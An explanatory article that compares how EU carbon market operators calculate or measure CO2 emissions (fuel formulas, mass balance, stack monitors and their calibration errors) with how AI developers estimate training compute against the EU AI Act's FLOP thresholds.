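# Calculating or measuring: fuel-based and stack-measured emissions, and their counterparts in estimating AI training compute

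## Why emissions and training compute are reported, and two ways to obtain the figures

Power stations and factories in the European Union report each year how much carbon dioxide they emitted, and companies that develop the largest AI models report how much computation they use to train them. A plant has to cover every tonne it reports with a permit that has a market price, and an AI developer takes on extra legal duties once its figure passes a threshold in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In both fields, a company can calculate the figure from what went into the process, such as the coal burned, or the size of the model and the amount of text processed in training. It can also measure the figure with instruments, such as gas analysers in a chimney or counters on computer chips.

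Emissions accounting is much older than compute accounting. The EU's carbon market opened in 2005, while the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only in August 2026. People writing rules for compute can therefore draw on the experience with carbon, provided that the methods correspond.

### Emissions trading and the value of a reported tonne

Under emissions trading, a government caps the total that a group of plants may emit and issues a matching number of allowances, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Every plant must hand over one allowance for each tonne it emits. Plants buy allowances at auction or from other companies, or receive some free, so a plant that can cut its emissions cheaply has a reason to do so and sell its spare allowances. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS),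 whose cap shrinks every year, covers power generation, heavy industry, shipping and part of aviation, which together produce about 40% of the Union's emissions, according to the European Commission's *Functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). The system raised €38.8 billion in 2024.

On land, the EU ETS applies to installations such as power stations, refineries and steelworks. In 2024 there were 8,704 of them, with verified emissions of about 1,033 million tonnes, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). About 71% emitted less than 50,000 tonnes that year, and only 567 emitted more than 500,000.

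The price of an allowance fell below €72 in February 2026, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices hit fresh lows as political rift over ETS intensifies* (2026), and ranged from about €77 to €86 in July, according to the energy journal RiEnergia. At €80, a power station that emits a million tonnes a year needs allowances worth €80 million. If it reports emissions 5% too low, the operator gains €4 million, even if it received its allowances free, because it can sell the spare ones. An error of 1% across all 8,704 installations would be worth more than €800 million.

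The plant's operator produces its own figure, following a monitoring plan that the authorities have approved, and an accredited outside verifier checks its annual report. National authorities then check the reports again, some more thoroughly than others. According to the European Commission, Swedish authorities analysed 5% of installations' reports for 2024 in detail, German authorities 27% and Polish authorities all of them. Nine countries fined a total of 31 installations for excess emissions.

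### What training an AI model involves

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Even a small modern model has hundreds of millions of them. The model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Training repeats one cycle an enormous number of times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a sequence of tokens through the function to predict the next one. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the function to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

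Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the term more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP count measures an amount of work, as tonnes measure an amount of gas. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Legal commentary often uses "FLOPS" for the amount, although many engineers use it for the rate.

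Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples. One model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another, with only 600 million parameters, took more compute, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

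Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

### The compute thresholds in the AI Act

Lawmakers would like to know in advance which models will be powerful enough to need supervision, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so training compute serves as a substitute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using it: more compute has generally gone with more capable models, a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the company's secrets. It also says that the link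 between compute and capability is loosening, because better algorithms deliver the same capability with less compute and companies now get some of their gains from techniques applied after the main training run.

EU rules use two main thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds that amount and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave it as the current value in July 2026. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider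 of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk (risk that could affect the Union as a whole), unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same class, based on criteria that include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*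 reproduces these criteria.

Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the existing threshold would catch too many models, including some from earlier generations. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. The law as amended in July 2026 keeps it at 10^25 and leaves the Commission the power to amend it, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

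Since 2 August 2026, a breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

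As with carbon emissions, the regulated company reports its own figure. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to track compute afterwards. In the notification, the provider states the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it arrived at the figure. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

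Which compute counts depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts the compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes, for example, generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer later discards. The same model can therefore have two different correct figures, and a figure for "training compute" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

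The two systems also differ in how much an error matters. In the carbon market every tonne has a price, so every error costs somebody money. Under the AI Act, duties depend on whether training compute exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an error matters only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. If a model's true figure is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate that is 5% low changes nothing. If the true figure is 1.02 × 10^25, the same error gives an estimate of 0.97 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies.

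### Calculating from inputs and reading an instrument

In the calculation-based approach, a power station's operator takes the quantity of fuel burned from its records and multiplies it by a factor for the carbon dioxide released per unit, without measuring the exhaust gas. In the measurement-based approach, the operator uses a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), a set of permanent instruments in the stack (the chimney) that measure the carbon dioxide concentration and the gas flow rate.

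For an AI model, the counterpart of the fuel calculation seems to be the architecture-based estimate, which calculates the number of operations from the model's structure and the data it processed. The counterpart of stack measurement is less clear. The hardware-based approach described by the Commission estimates compute from the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Much of this is arithmetic on records, and some of the inputs may be assumptions. Stricter hardware metering would mean reading what the chips did from counters, power sensors or logs, without relying on the model formula.

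### Bias, random error and independence

Any of these methods can be wrong, and the kind of error matters as much as its size. One kind is bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction. If a man who weighs 80 kg uses a bathroom scale that reads 5% high, it shows 84 kg every time, and the average of a hundred weighings is still 84 kg.

Now suppose he has a scale that is right on average but whose readings scatter by about 5%, or 4 kg, above and below the truth. This is random error. Averaging shrinks it in proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so after a hundred weighings the typical error of the average is 4 kg divided by 10, or 0.4 kg. Repeated weighings reveal this scatter, but they can't reveal the bias of the scale that always reads high. To detect that bias, he needs to check the scale against a known weight or another scale.

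The comparison helps only if the two scales are independent, meaning that whatever makes one wrong does not also make the other wrong. Two scales from a batch with the same badly set spring will both show 84 kg. Two scales will also agree if somebody adjusted one to match the other. Statisticians express this overlap as a correlation r between the errors, which here runs from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors). If each scale scatters by 5%, the average of the two scatters by 5% × √((1 + r)/2). That is 3.5% when the errors are unrelated and the full 5% when they are identical, so in the second case the extra scale adds nothing. Even with independent scales, a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

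If all 8,704 installations in the carbon market were the same size and each made its own random error of 5%, the errors would largely cancel, and the total would be off by only about 0.05%. Real installations differ greatly in size, so their errors cancel less than that. A 5% bias that they all shared, say from a faulty standard factor for coal, would not cancel and would misstate the total by some 52 million tonnes, worth about €4 billion at €80 a tonne. A compute notification concerns a single model, so errors in the figures for other models cannot offset its error.

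Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both an architecture-based and a hardware-based figure and treat a large difference between them as a sign of a problem. The proposal assumes that the two figures are at least partly independent. Fuel records and stack measurements plausibly are, since an operator weighs or meters the fuel before it enters the boiler and the monitor analyses the gas on its way out. The two compute methods are less clearly independent, because a developer can fill a gap in its hardware records with a number calculated from the model's architecture.

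## Calculating carbon dioxide from fuel records

To calculate emissions, a power station's operator needs to know how much fuel was burned and how much carbon it contained. Burning does not create or destroy carbon atoms. Most of those in the fuel leave through the stack as carbon dioxide, a few leave as carbon monoxide, some stay in the ash as unburnt carbon, and in a factory some end up in the product. The operator can therefore subtract the carbon in ash and products from the carbon that went in to find how much was emitted.

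Atomic weights give the conversion from carbon to carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a relative mass of about 12, and the two oxygen atoms that join it add about 32, so 12 tonnes of carbon make about 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which contains the monitoring rules for the EU ETS, fixes the ratio at 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of carbon.

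### The EU standard formula

For fuels, the rules reach the carbon by way of heat. Current guidance from the European Commission gives this formula:

Emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × (1 − zero-rated fraction) × oxidation factor

Operators state the fuel quantity in tonnes or, for gas, in cubic metres at a standard temperature and pressure. The net calorific value is the heat that a unit of fuel releases when it burns completely, less the heat needed to evaporate the water that forms. Multiplying the two gives the total heat. The regulation uses "activity data" for both the fuel quantity and the total heat.

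The emission factor converts heat into carbon dioxide, on the assumption that all the carbon burns. A factor based on heat is more stable than one based on weight. Moisture and ash add weight to coal but no carbon or heat, so the carbon per tonne can vary considerably between deliveries, while the carbon per gigajoule varies much less.

The oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. If 1% of it stays in the ash, the factor is 0.99. Carbon monoxide counts as if it were carbon dioxide. The simplest option in the rules is to set the factor to 1, which slightly overstates emissions.

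Older versions of the formula use a biomass fraction instead of the zero-rated fraction. Both remove carbon that the law counts as zero, chiefly carbon from wood and other biomass that meets EU sustainability criteria. Operators must treat biomass that fails the criteria as fossil fuel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2493* (2024) extended the zero rating to certain synthetic fuels. The exclusion is a legal convention, since burning wood still releases carbon dioxide through the stack.

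A power station that burns 1 million tonnes of coal with a net calorific value of 25 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne releases 25 million GJ of heat. With an emission factor of 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per GJ, typical of bituminous coal, emissions come to 2.365 million tonnes. At €80 a tonne, the allowances cost about €189 million. Dividing 2.365 million by 3.664 gives the coal's carbon content, about 645,000 tonnes, or roughly 65% of its weight.

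If the operator can show by analysis that 1% of the carbon stayed in the ash, the reported figure falls by about 24,000 tonnes, worth €1.9 million. If 10% of the carbon came from qualifying wood, the reported figure would fall to about 2.13 million tonnes, although the stack would release as much carbon dioxide as before.

### How the errors combine

The regulation sets limits, called tiers, on the uncertainty of the annual fuel quantity. They run from ±7.5% in tier 1 to ±1.5% in tier 4, at 95% confidence, meaning the true value should lie inside the range 95 times out of 100. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year normally have to meet the highest tier, unless they can show it is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. For the million tonnes of coal in the example, ±1.5% is 15,000 tonnes of coal, which emits about 35,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned.

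Weighing is only one source of error. A laboratory finds the heating value from a small sample that has to stand for thousands of tonnes of coal. Suppose the weight is uncertain by 1.5%, the sample could misrepresent the coal's heating value by 2%, and the laboratory's own measurement could be off by 1%. Adding these gives 4.5%, but that would require all the errors to point the same way at once. If they are independent, they partly offset each other, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

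√(1.5² + 2² + 1²) = 2.7%

The largest error has the most effect on the total. Halving the weighing error would reduce the total error to 2.4%, while halving the sampling error would reduce it to 2.1%.

Measuring fuel over many deliveries reduces the uncertainty in the total, within limits. The European Commission (2021) gives the example of a plant that receives 750,000 litres of heating oil a year in 30 tanker loads. The meter on each tanker is accurate to 0.5%, and readings of the plant's storage tank at the start and end of the year are each uncertain by 1,000 litres. If all these errors are independent, the year's consumption is uncertain by only 0.21%. If the tanker meters all err in the same direction, and the two tank readings do too, the uncertainty is 0.57%. The operator then has to convert litres to tonnes, and the density of the oil is uncertain by about 3%. This raises the total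 uncertainty to just over 3%, so more accurate tanker meters would barely reduce it.

Coal plants often weigh every delivery on the same belt weigher, a scale built into a conveyor. If the weigher is out of adjustment, it misreads every load in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out. The European Commission therefore gives the year's total the same percentage uncertainty as the weigher, however many loads there were.

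A wrong emission factor has the same effect. If the coal releases 96.5 kg per GJ but the operator uses 94.6, the calculation is 2% too low for every delivery. In the example, the plant would under-report by 47,500 tonnes a year, worth €3.8 million, and weighing the coal more often would not reveal the error.

In *EU Emission Trading Related CO2 Monitoring in Power Plants*, Majanne, Korpela and Uotila applied the standard formula to 26 days of operation at a large coal-fired plant that supplies heat and electricity. They calculated emissions of 85,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide with an uncertainty of 1.2%, within the 1.5% limit. They took the 1.2% from the plant's official uncertainty assessment, and they caution that manufacturers state instrument accuracy for ideal conditions, while the conditions in an installed system may be far from ideal.

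### Default factors and laboratory analysis

An operator can take the heating value and emission factor from a table or have a laboratory determine them. At the lowest tier, it uses standard values from an annex to the regulation. At the next tier, it uses the factors from its country's national greenhouse gas inventory, or values that the fuel supplier guarantees. Some operators may also infer the emission factor from a property that is easier to measure, such as the density of an oil. At the highest tier, the operator has a laboratory, normally an accredited one, analyse samples of the fuel according to a sampling plan that the authority has approved.

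The UK government, which runs its own carbon market on similar rules, describes a default as usually an average or conservative value for large quantities of a material. An analysis applies only to the batch sampled. If a plant's coal differs from the average, a default therefore biases its calculated emissions. Analysis replaces that fixed error with sampling errors that vary from batch to batch and partly cancel out over the year, unless the sampling is also biased, for example because workers always scoop from the dry top of a load.

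If operators could choose freely between default values and analyses, one with unusually carbon-rich coal would prefer the average. The European Commission therefore limits the choice according to the size of the plant and the importance of the fuel. The authority may approve a new default value only if the operator shows that it makes the result more accurate. An operator that commissions analyses must use all the results, not only the favourable ones.

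Under the rules, the authority weighs the cost of analysis against the likely gain. When an operator argues that switching from defaults to analysis would be unreasonably expensive, the authority assumes an improvement equal to 1% of the fuel's annual emissions. At €80 a tonne, that improvement is worth €1.9 million a year for the coal plant in the example, but only €24,000 for a plant that emits 30,000 tonnes.

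Detailed analysis adds little accuracy for some fuels. Heating oil, kerosene, propane and other standard commercial fuels vary so little in heating value (by no more than 1%, at 95% confidence) that even large plants may use simpler factors for them. Similarly, the authority may accept less frequent analyses if the fuel's past variation was no more than a third of the uncertainty allowed in measuring its quantity. If that limit is 1.5%, the variation can be at most 0.5%, and the combined uncertainty is at most √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58%, which is only 0.08 percentage points above the limit for quantity alone.

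### Mass balance for steel and chemicals

The standard formula suits a boiler, where almost all the carbon burns. It suits a steelworks or chemical plant less well, because much of the carbon can leave in the products. These sites can use a mass balance, which adds up the carbon in everything that enters, subtracts the carbon in everything that leaves as a product or waste, and treats the remainder as emissions:

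Emissions = 3.664 × (carbon in − carbon out)

The European Commission illustrates this with a hypothetical steelworks that melts scrap in an electric furnace. The pig iron contains carbon equivalent to 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the alloying materials 2,000 tonnes and the scrap 1,000 tonnes. The finished steel retains carbon equivalent to 1,000 tonnes, which leaves 7,000 tonnes of emissions. The steelworks also burns natural gas for heating and calculates those emissions with the standard formula. Operators may combine methods at one site as long as they count all emissions exactly once.

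The more of its carbon a plant sells in products, the less precisely a mass balance can determine the small part that escapes, because the errors in two large quantities carry over into their difference. For example, suppose a chemical plant takes in 100,000 tonnes of carbon and sells 80,000 tonnes of it in plastics. The remaining 20,000 tonnes become about 73,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the two larger quantities are each measured to within 1.5%, their errors are 1,500 and 1,200 tonnes, which combine to about 1,900 tonnes, or nearly 10% of the carbon emitted.

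Mass balance also meant that an operator using both fossil and plant-based raw materials could reduce its taxable emissions to almost nothing by attributing the fossil carbon to its products and the biomass carbon to its chimney emissions. The European Commission closed this loophole in 2024 by requiring evidence that the products contain as much zero-rated carbon as the raw materials did.

### Records that other companies hold

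Most power stations buy their fuel, so the supplier has its own record of how much it sold them. The regulation allows an operator to take quantities from a supplier's invoices if the two companies are independent and the supplier's instruments are more reliable than the operator's. The two companies also benefit from opposite errors, because the buyer pays too much if the scale reads high and too little if it reads low.

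A public authority or an accredited body tests and calibrates many commercial scales and meters to keep trade fair, an arrangement called legal metrological control. The operator can then use the maximum error that national law allows for the instrument as the instrument's uncertainty, without further proof. With natural gas, the supplier often owns the meter while the plant's staff take the readings, so both sides can check the quantity.

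A verifier can audit the calculated figure by redoing the multiplication from the invoices, the opening and closing stocks, and the laboratory certificates. Operators have to keep the data for ten years. To hide 5% of its coal, the plant in the example would have to account for 50,000 tonnes that a supplier had delivered and charged for. An inspector could check the yard if the plant claimed the coal was still there.

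But these documents are not always independent, since the invoice, the delivery note and the operator's ledger may all copy one weighbridge reading. For a more independent check, Majanne and colleagues used the heat in the boiler's steam to estimate how much fuel the boiler had burned, and the resulting emissions almost matched those from the fuel records. This tests the weighing, but both calculations use the same data on the coal's composition, so a wrong emission factor could distort both.

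### Where the calculation breaks down

Fuel records are least useful when nobody knows what the fuel is made of. A truckload of mixed waste may contain plastic, food, wood and metal in quite different proportions from the next, so a small sample is a poor guide to the contents of either. The European Commission describes a recycling plant that burns scrap from electronic devices, which varies too much for the plant to use the ordinary tiers. Such a plant may use a "fall-back" method, such as estimating the carbon from the heat and materials entering and leaving the kiln. It must assess the uncertainty of its figure every year and keep the uncertainty of the site's total emissions within a limit of 2.5% to 7.5%, depending on the site's size.

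An operator that relies on delivery records calculates the coal it burned as the coal received, minus any it passed on, plus the stock at the start of the year, minus the stock at the end. A surveyor can measure the volume of a coal heap, but its density depends on how far the coal has settled. If the plant in the example keeps 200,000 tonnes in its yard and each survey is uncertain by 10%, the two surveys together make the year's consumption uncertain by about 28,000 tonnes. That is 2.8% of the coal burned, almost twice the 1.5% limit, before any error in weighing the deliveries. The survey error does not build up over time, because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so coal missing from one report is counted in the next. A plant can avoid this error by weighing the coal between the heap and the boiler, as the plant in Majanne and colleagues' study does.

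Fuel records can also miss carbon dioxide that does not come from the fuel. Many coal plants use limestone to remove sulphur from their exhaust gas, and the limestone releases carbon dioxide that the operator has to calculate separately.

The method depends on nearly all the carbon in a burning fuel becoming carbon dioxide. When an element can end up in several gases, in proportions that depend on the temperature or the catalyst, the amount of any one gas cannot be calculated from records of the inputs. This is why EU rules require plants to measure nitrous oxide.

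## Measuring carbon dioxide continuously in the stack

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) calculates emissions without fuel records. Its computer multiplies the carbon dioxide concentration in the stack by the gas flow to get each hour's emissions, then adds the hourly figures to get the annual total.

American coal plants have measured carbon dioxide continuously in the stack since the 1990s. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published Part 75, the monitoring rules for a programme to reduce acid rain. The programme capped only sulphur dioxide, but plants had to report carbon dioxide too. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), every coal-fired unit in the programme was using stack measurement at the time, although the rules also allowed plants to calculate their carbon dioxide emissions.

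### From the gas to the annual total

An extractive system draws gas out of the stack through a probe and pumps it along a tube to an analyser in a climate-controlled shelter. An in-situ system analyses the gas inside the stack, either near a probe or by sending a beam of light across to a detector. Many analysers use infrared light. Carbon dioxide absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so the more carbon dioxide there is, the less light gets through.

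Exhaust gas also contains water vapour, which would condense in a cool tube. Some extractive systems therefore dry the sample, while others dilute it with enough clean air to prevent condensation. Drying raises carbon dioxide's share of the remaining gas. If a dried sample contains 12% carbon dioxide, but 10% of the gas in the stack is water, the share in the stack is 12% × 0.9, or 10.8%. Flow monitors always measure the gas with its water, so an operator who forgot this correction would overstate emissions by 11%. To find the water content, plants use a moisture sensor, compare oxygen readings from wet and dry gas, or use a default value for the fuel.

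Some plants measure oxygen and calculate the carbon dioxide from it. Air is 20.9% oxygen and burning uses it up, so less oxygen in the exhaust means more carbon dioxide. The conversion depends on the fuel. In the Part 75 table, bituminous coal that burns with exactly the air it needs produces 9,780 cubic feet of dry exhaust per million British thermal units of heat (about 1.06 GJ), including 1,800 cubic feet of carbon dioxide, or 18.4%. If the exhaust contains 6% oxygen, surplus air has diluted it and the carbon dioxide share falls to 18.4% × (20.9 − 6)/20.9, or 13.1%. Because this method relies on a table value for the fuel, it is less independent of the fuel calculation than measuring carbon dioxide directly.

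For the flow, most coal plants use ultrasound, as Bryant, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions* (2018), a workshop report from the US measurement institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two devices on opposite sides of the stack, one higher than the other, send pulses of sound to each other along a slanting path. The pulse that travels up with the gas arrives sooner than the one that travels down against it. If L is the length of the path, θ its angle to the stack's axis, and t₁ and t₂ the travel times up and down, the gas rises at a speed of

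v = L/(2 cos θ) × (1/t₁ − 1/t₂)

The speed of sound cancels out of the calculation. In a stack 6.8 metres wide, with a path at 45° and gas rising at 16 metres per second, the two travel times differ by less than two thousandths of a second. The system multiplies the gas's speed by the stack's cross-sectional area to get the volume of gas flowing per second, then converts that volume to a standard temperature and pressure.

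Under Part 75, each instrument must take a reading at least once every 15 minutes, and the computer averages the readings over the hour. J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023) reproduces the official equation for the hourly emissions:

E = K × C × Q

E is the emission rate in short tons per hour (a short ton is 2,000 pounds, or 907 kg), C is the percentage of carbon dioxide in the wet gas, and Q is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. A standard cubic foot of pure carbon dioxide weighs about 0.114 pounds, or 5.7 × 10^-5 short tons. The constant K is a hundredth of that, 5.7 × 10^-7, because C is a percentage. Environment Canada's *Reference Method for Source Testing* uses the same calculation in metric units, with a density of 1.8 kg per cubic metre.

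Suppose 80 million standard cubic feet of gas leave the stack in an hour and 12% of it is carbon dioxide. The emissions are

5.7 × 10^-7 × 12 × 80,000,000 = 547 short tons

or about 496 tonnes. If the flow monitor reads 6% high, it shows 84.8 million cubic feet, and the result rises to 580 short tons. Because the equation is a simple product, any percentage error in the flow becomes the same percentage error in the emissions.

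The computer multiplies each hourly rate by the fraction of the hour in which the plant burned fuel, then totals the results by quarter and year. Emissions during start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions count too, and for hours without valid readings the operator has to use substitute values, which tend to be high. If the plant in the example ran for 8,000 hours at this rate, the 6% error would add 238,000 tonnes to its annual total. At €80 a tonne, that would cost it €19 million.

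If each hourly reading had an independent random error of 5%, the error in the total over 8,000 hours would be 0.06%, so the accuracy of the annual figure depends almost entirely on calibration.

### Checking the concentration and the flow

Plants check the concentration analyser every day with gas from two cylinders, one containing little or no carbon dioxide and the other a known, higher percentage. To be certified, an analyser must read within 0.5 percentage points of the known value on seven successive days. At a concentration of 12%, that allows a relative error of about 4%. Every quarter, the operator also tests the analyser's accuracy across its range with gases of different concentrations.

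The gas in the cylinders is traceable to NIST, which means an unbroken series of comparisons links it to a national standard. Bryant and colleagues report that NIST has certified more than 19,000 gas mixtures since 1992, and that in 2006 and 2008 it audited the companies that supply calibration gas.

Flow monitors have no equivalent of the gas cylinder, because nobody can send a precisely known flow through a working stack several metres wide. Their daily test uses a reference signal, which can reveal a fault in the instrument but not how fast the gas is moving. Johnson, Shinder and colleagues (2016), in *NIST Programs to Advance Accurate, Internationally-Recognized Stack Emissions Measurements*, concluded that no traceability path existed for stack flow.

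Plants check their permanent monitoring system with a relative accuracy test audit (RATA), usually once a year. Testers bring temporary equipment and compare its readings with those the permanent system takes of the same gas at the same time. For the concentration, they use a second analyser, which they calibrate with certified gas. For the flow, they push a pitot probe, a rod with small openings for measuring the pressure of the moving gas, through ports in the stack wall. They measure the speed at a dozen or more points along two lines that cross at right angles. Each point represents an equal share of the stack's cross-sectional area, so the average speed times the total area gives the flow.

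The flow monitor passes if it agrees with the probe to within 10%. In practice, operators also adjust the monitor to match the probe, so any bias in the probe carries over to the monitor. Bryant and colleagues warn that a monitor can agree well with the probe year after year and still be substantially wrong.

Part 75 also has a bias test. If the audit shows that the flow monitor reads lower than the probe by more than chance would explain, the operator must scale up all later readings, but no correction is required if the monitor reads higher. The rule protects against under-reporting, provided that the probe is accurate.

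### How swirling gas misleads the probe

In a long straight pipe, gas flows parallel to the walls. But exhaust gas passes through fans, narrowing ducts and bends on its way to the stack, and often turns a sharp corner at the base of the stack. It then rises in a twisting flow that is faster on one side than the other. Where several boilers share a stack, the flow pattern also changes with how many are running.

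The usual instrument for flow audits is the S-probe, which has two openings back to back. When one faces the oncoming gas and the other faces away, the pressure at the front is higher, and the speed follows from the difference:

v = C × √(2Δp/ρ)

Here Δp is the pressure difference, ρ is the density of the gas, and C is a calibration factor, for which EPA's default is 0.84. The tester wants only the part of the speed that carries gas up the stack, so the direction of the flow matters too. The tester can rotate the probe about its own length to measure yaw, the angle by which the gas veers to the left or right of the probe. The gas can also tilt along the length of the probe, towards or away from the wall, but an S-probe can't detect this angle, called pitch.

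Ignoring a pitch of 10° causes an error of about 1.5% from geometry alone, because the upward part of the speed is cos 10°, or 0.985, of the whole. Pitch also changes the pressures at the probe's two openings. NIST tested ten S-probes from different manufacturers in a wind tunnel and found that pitch altered their calibration by up to 5 to 10%. At a pitch of 10°, the default calibration factor gave errors of about 5%.

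Handling the probe adds to the error, because the tester usually turns it by hand while watching a pressure gauge whose needle is rarely steady in a turbulent stack. Johnson, Shinder and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Nulling Measurements of Flue Gas Flows in a Coal-Fired Power Plant Stack*, explain that a badly aligned S-probe reads high, so misalignment and pitch both bias the result upward. Testers can also overestimate the flow if they ignore the slow layer of gas along the wall.

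EPA also allows testers to use three-dimensional probes, which have five openings in a prism-shaped or spherical head and can measure yaw, pitch and speed. Testers have mostly stayed with the S-probe because it is cheap and sturdy, and its larger openings are less likely to clog with droplets and ash. The time a test takes also matters, because the plant has to hold its output at a set level during the audit, whatever its customers need.

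Swirl also affects ultrasonic monitors, because sideways flow in the direction of a slanted sound pulse speeds the pulse up. With a path at 45°, gas that rises at 16 metres per second and drifts sideways at 2.4 seems to rise at 18.4, an error of 15%. A second path that slants the opposite way in the same plane gives 13.6, and the average of the two is 16. This arrangement, called an X-pattern, cancels the error completely only if both paths meet the same sideways flow.

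### NIST's smokestack simulator

To measure these errors, NIST built a horizontal model stack 1.2 metres in diameter, about a tenth as wide as a large real one. It uses ordinary air, since flow instruments respond mainly to how the gas moves and hardly at all to its composition. Fans draw the air through an intake that removes almost all the swirl, and an ultrasonic meter with eight paths measures the smooth flow. The air then turns a sharp corner, which makes it swirl as it would in a stack, and enters the section where researchers test the instruments. No air is lost on the way, so the reading before the corner gives the true flow after it, with an uncertainty that NIST puts at 0.7%.

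The researchers tested the probes at 12 points, as in a real audit, and ran the ultrasonic monitors without first adjusting them to a probe. Bryant and colleagues give these results:

| Instrument | Difference from the true flow |
|---|---|
| S-probe with EPA's default factor | 6.7% high |
| S-probe calibrated in a wind tunnel | 4.3% high |
| Prism probe | 3.6% high |
| Spherical probe, rotated at each point | 1.3% high |
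| Spherical probe, not rotated | 0.8% low |
| Single-path monitor, two of three positions | 14 to 17% |
| Single-path monitor, third position | 5 to 6% |
| Crossed-path monitor | less than 0.5% |

Other NIST summaries give similar figures. *Progress Towards Accurate Monitoring of Flue Gas Emissions* (Johnson, Shinder and colleagues, 2018) gives an error of 5 to 6% for S-probe audits, and *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions* (Bryant and Johnson, 2017) gives 1 to 3% for three-dimensional probes.

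An audit would remove most of the 14 to 17% error, so a single-path monitor in service would have a smaller one. After the adjustment, the monitor has roughly the same error as the probe, plus any error that varies with the flow. In the simulator, the single-path error changed by about 3% between low and high speeds, so a correction made at one speed would be slightly off at another.

An audit can make an accurate monitor less accurate. Suppose a plant buys a crossed-path monitor that shows the true speed of 16 metres per second, while the tester's cheaper S-probe reads 6% high and shows 17. The monitor passes because the difference is within 10%. But it appears to read low, so under the bias test the operator would have to scale its readings up by 6%, which would add the probe's error to the plant's reports.

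These numbers come from one model stack with one main swirl pattern. At the same workshop, the Colorado Engineering Experiment Station, a flow-testing laboratory, presented blind tests of six commercial technologies in a pipe 25 cm wide. After a bend, a single-path meter was wrong by up to 25%, a two-path meter by up to 10% and a four-path meter by about 2%. The ranking supports NIST's advice to use more paths, but the two-path error is far larger than NIST's 0.5%. A two-path meter's accuracy evidently depends on where the paths lie and how the gas swirls.

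A field test also suggests that the S-probe's bias varies from stack to stack. Johnson and colleagues' 2019 study tested a coal plant's stack where the testing platform was only 3.8 stack diameters above a right-angle bend, and the gas near the wall veered by almost 30°. Testers had earlier adjusted the stack's crossed-path monitor to match an S-probe. The team's spherical probes measured a flow 0.7% below the monitor's at high output and 2% above it at low output. If the S-probe had been biased by 6% in the earlier audit, the gap would have been larger. The measurements probably agreed closely because the pitch was less than 5°, so the S-probe's main weakness had little effect.

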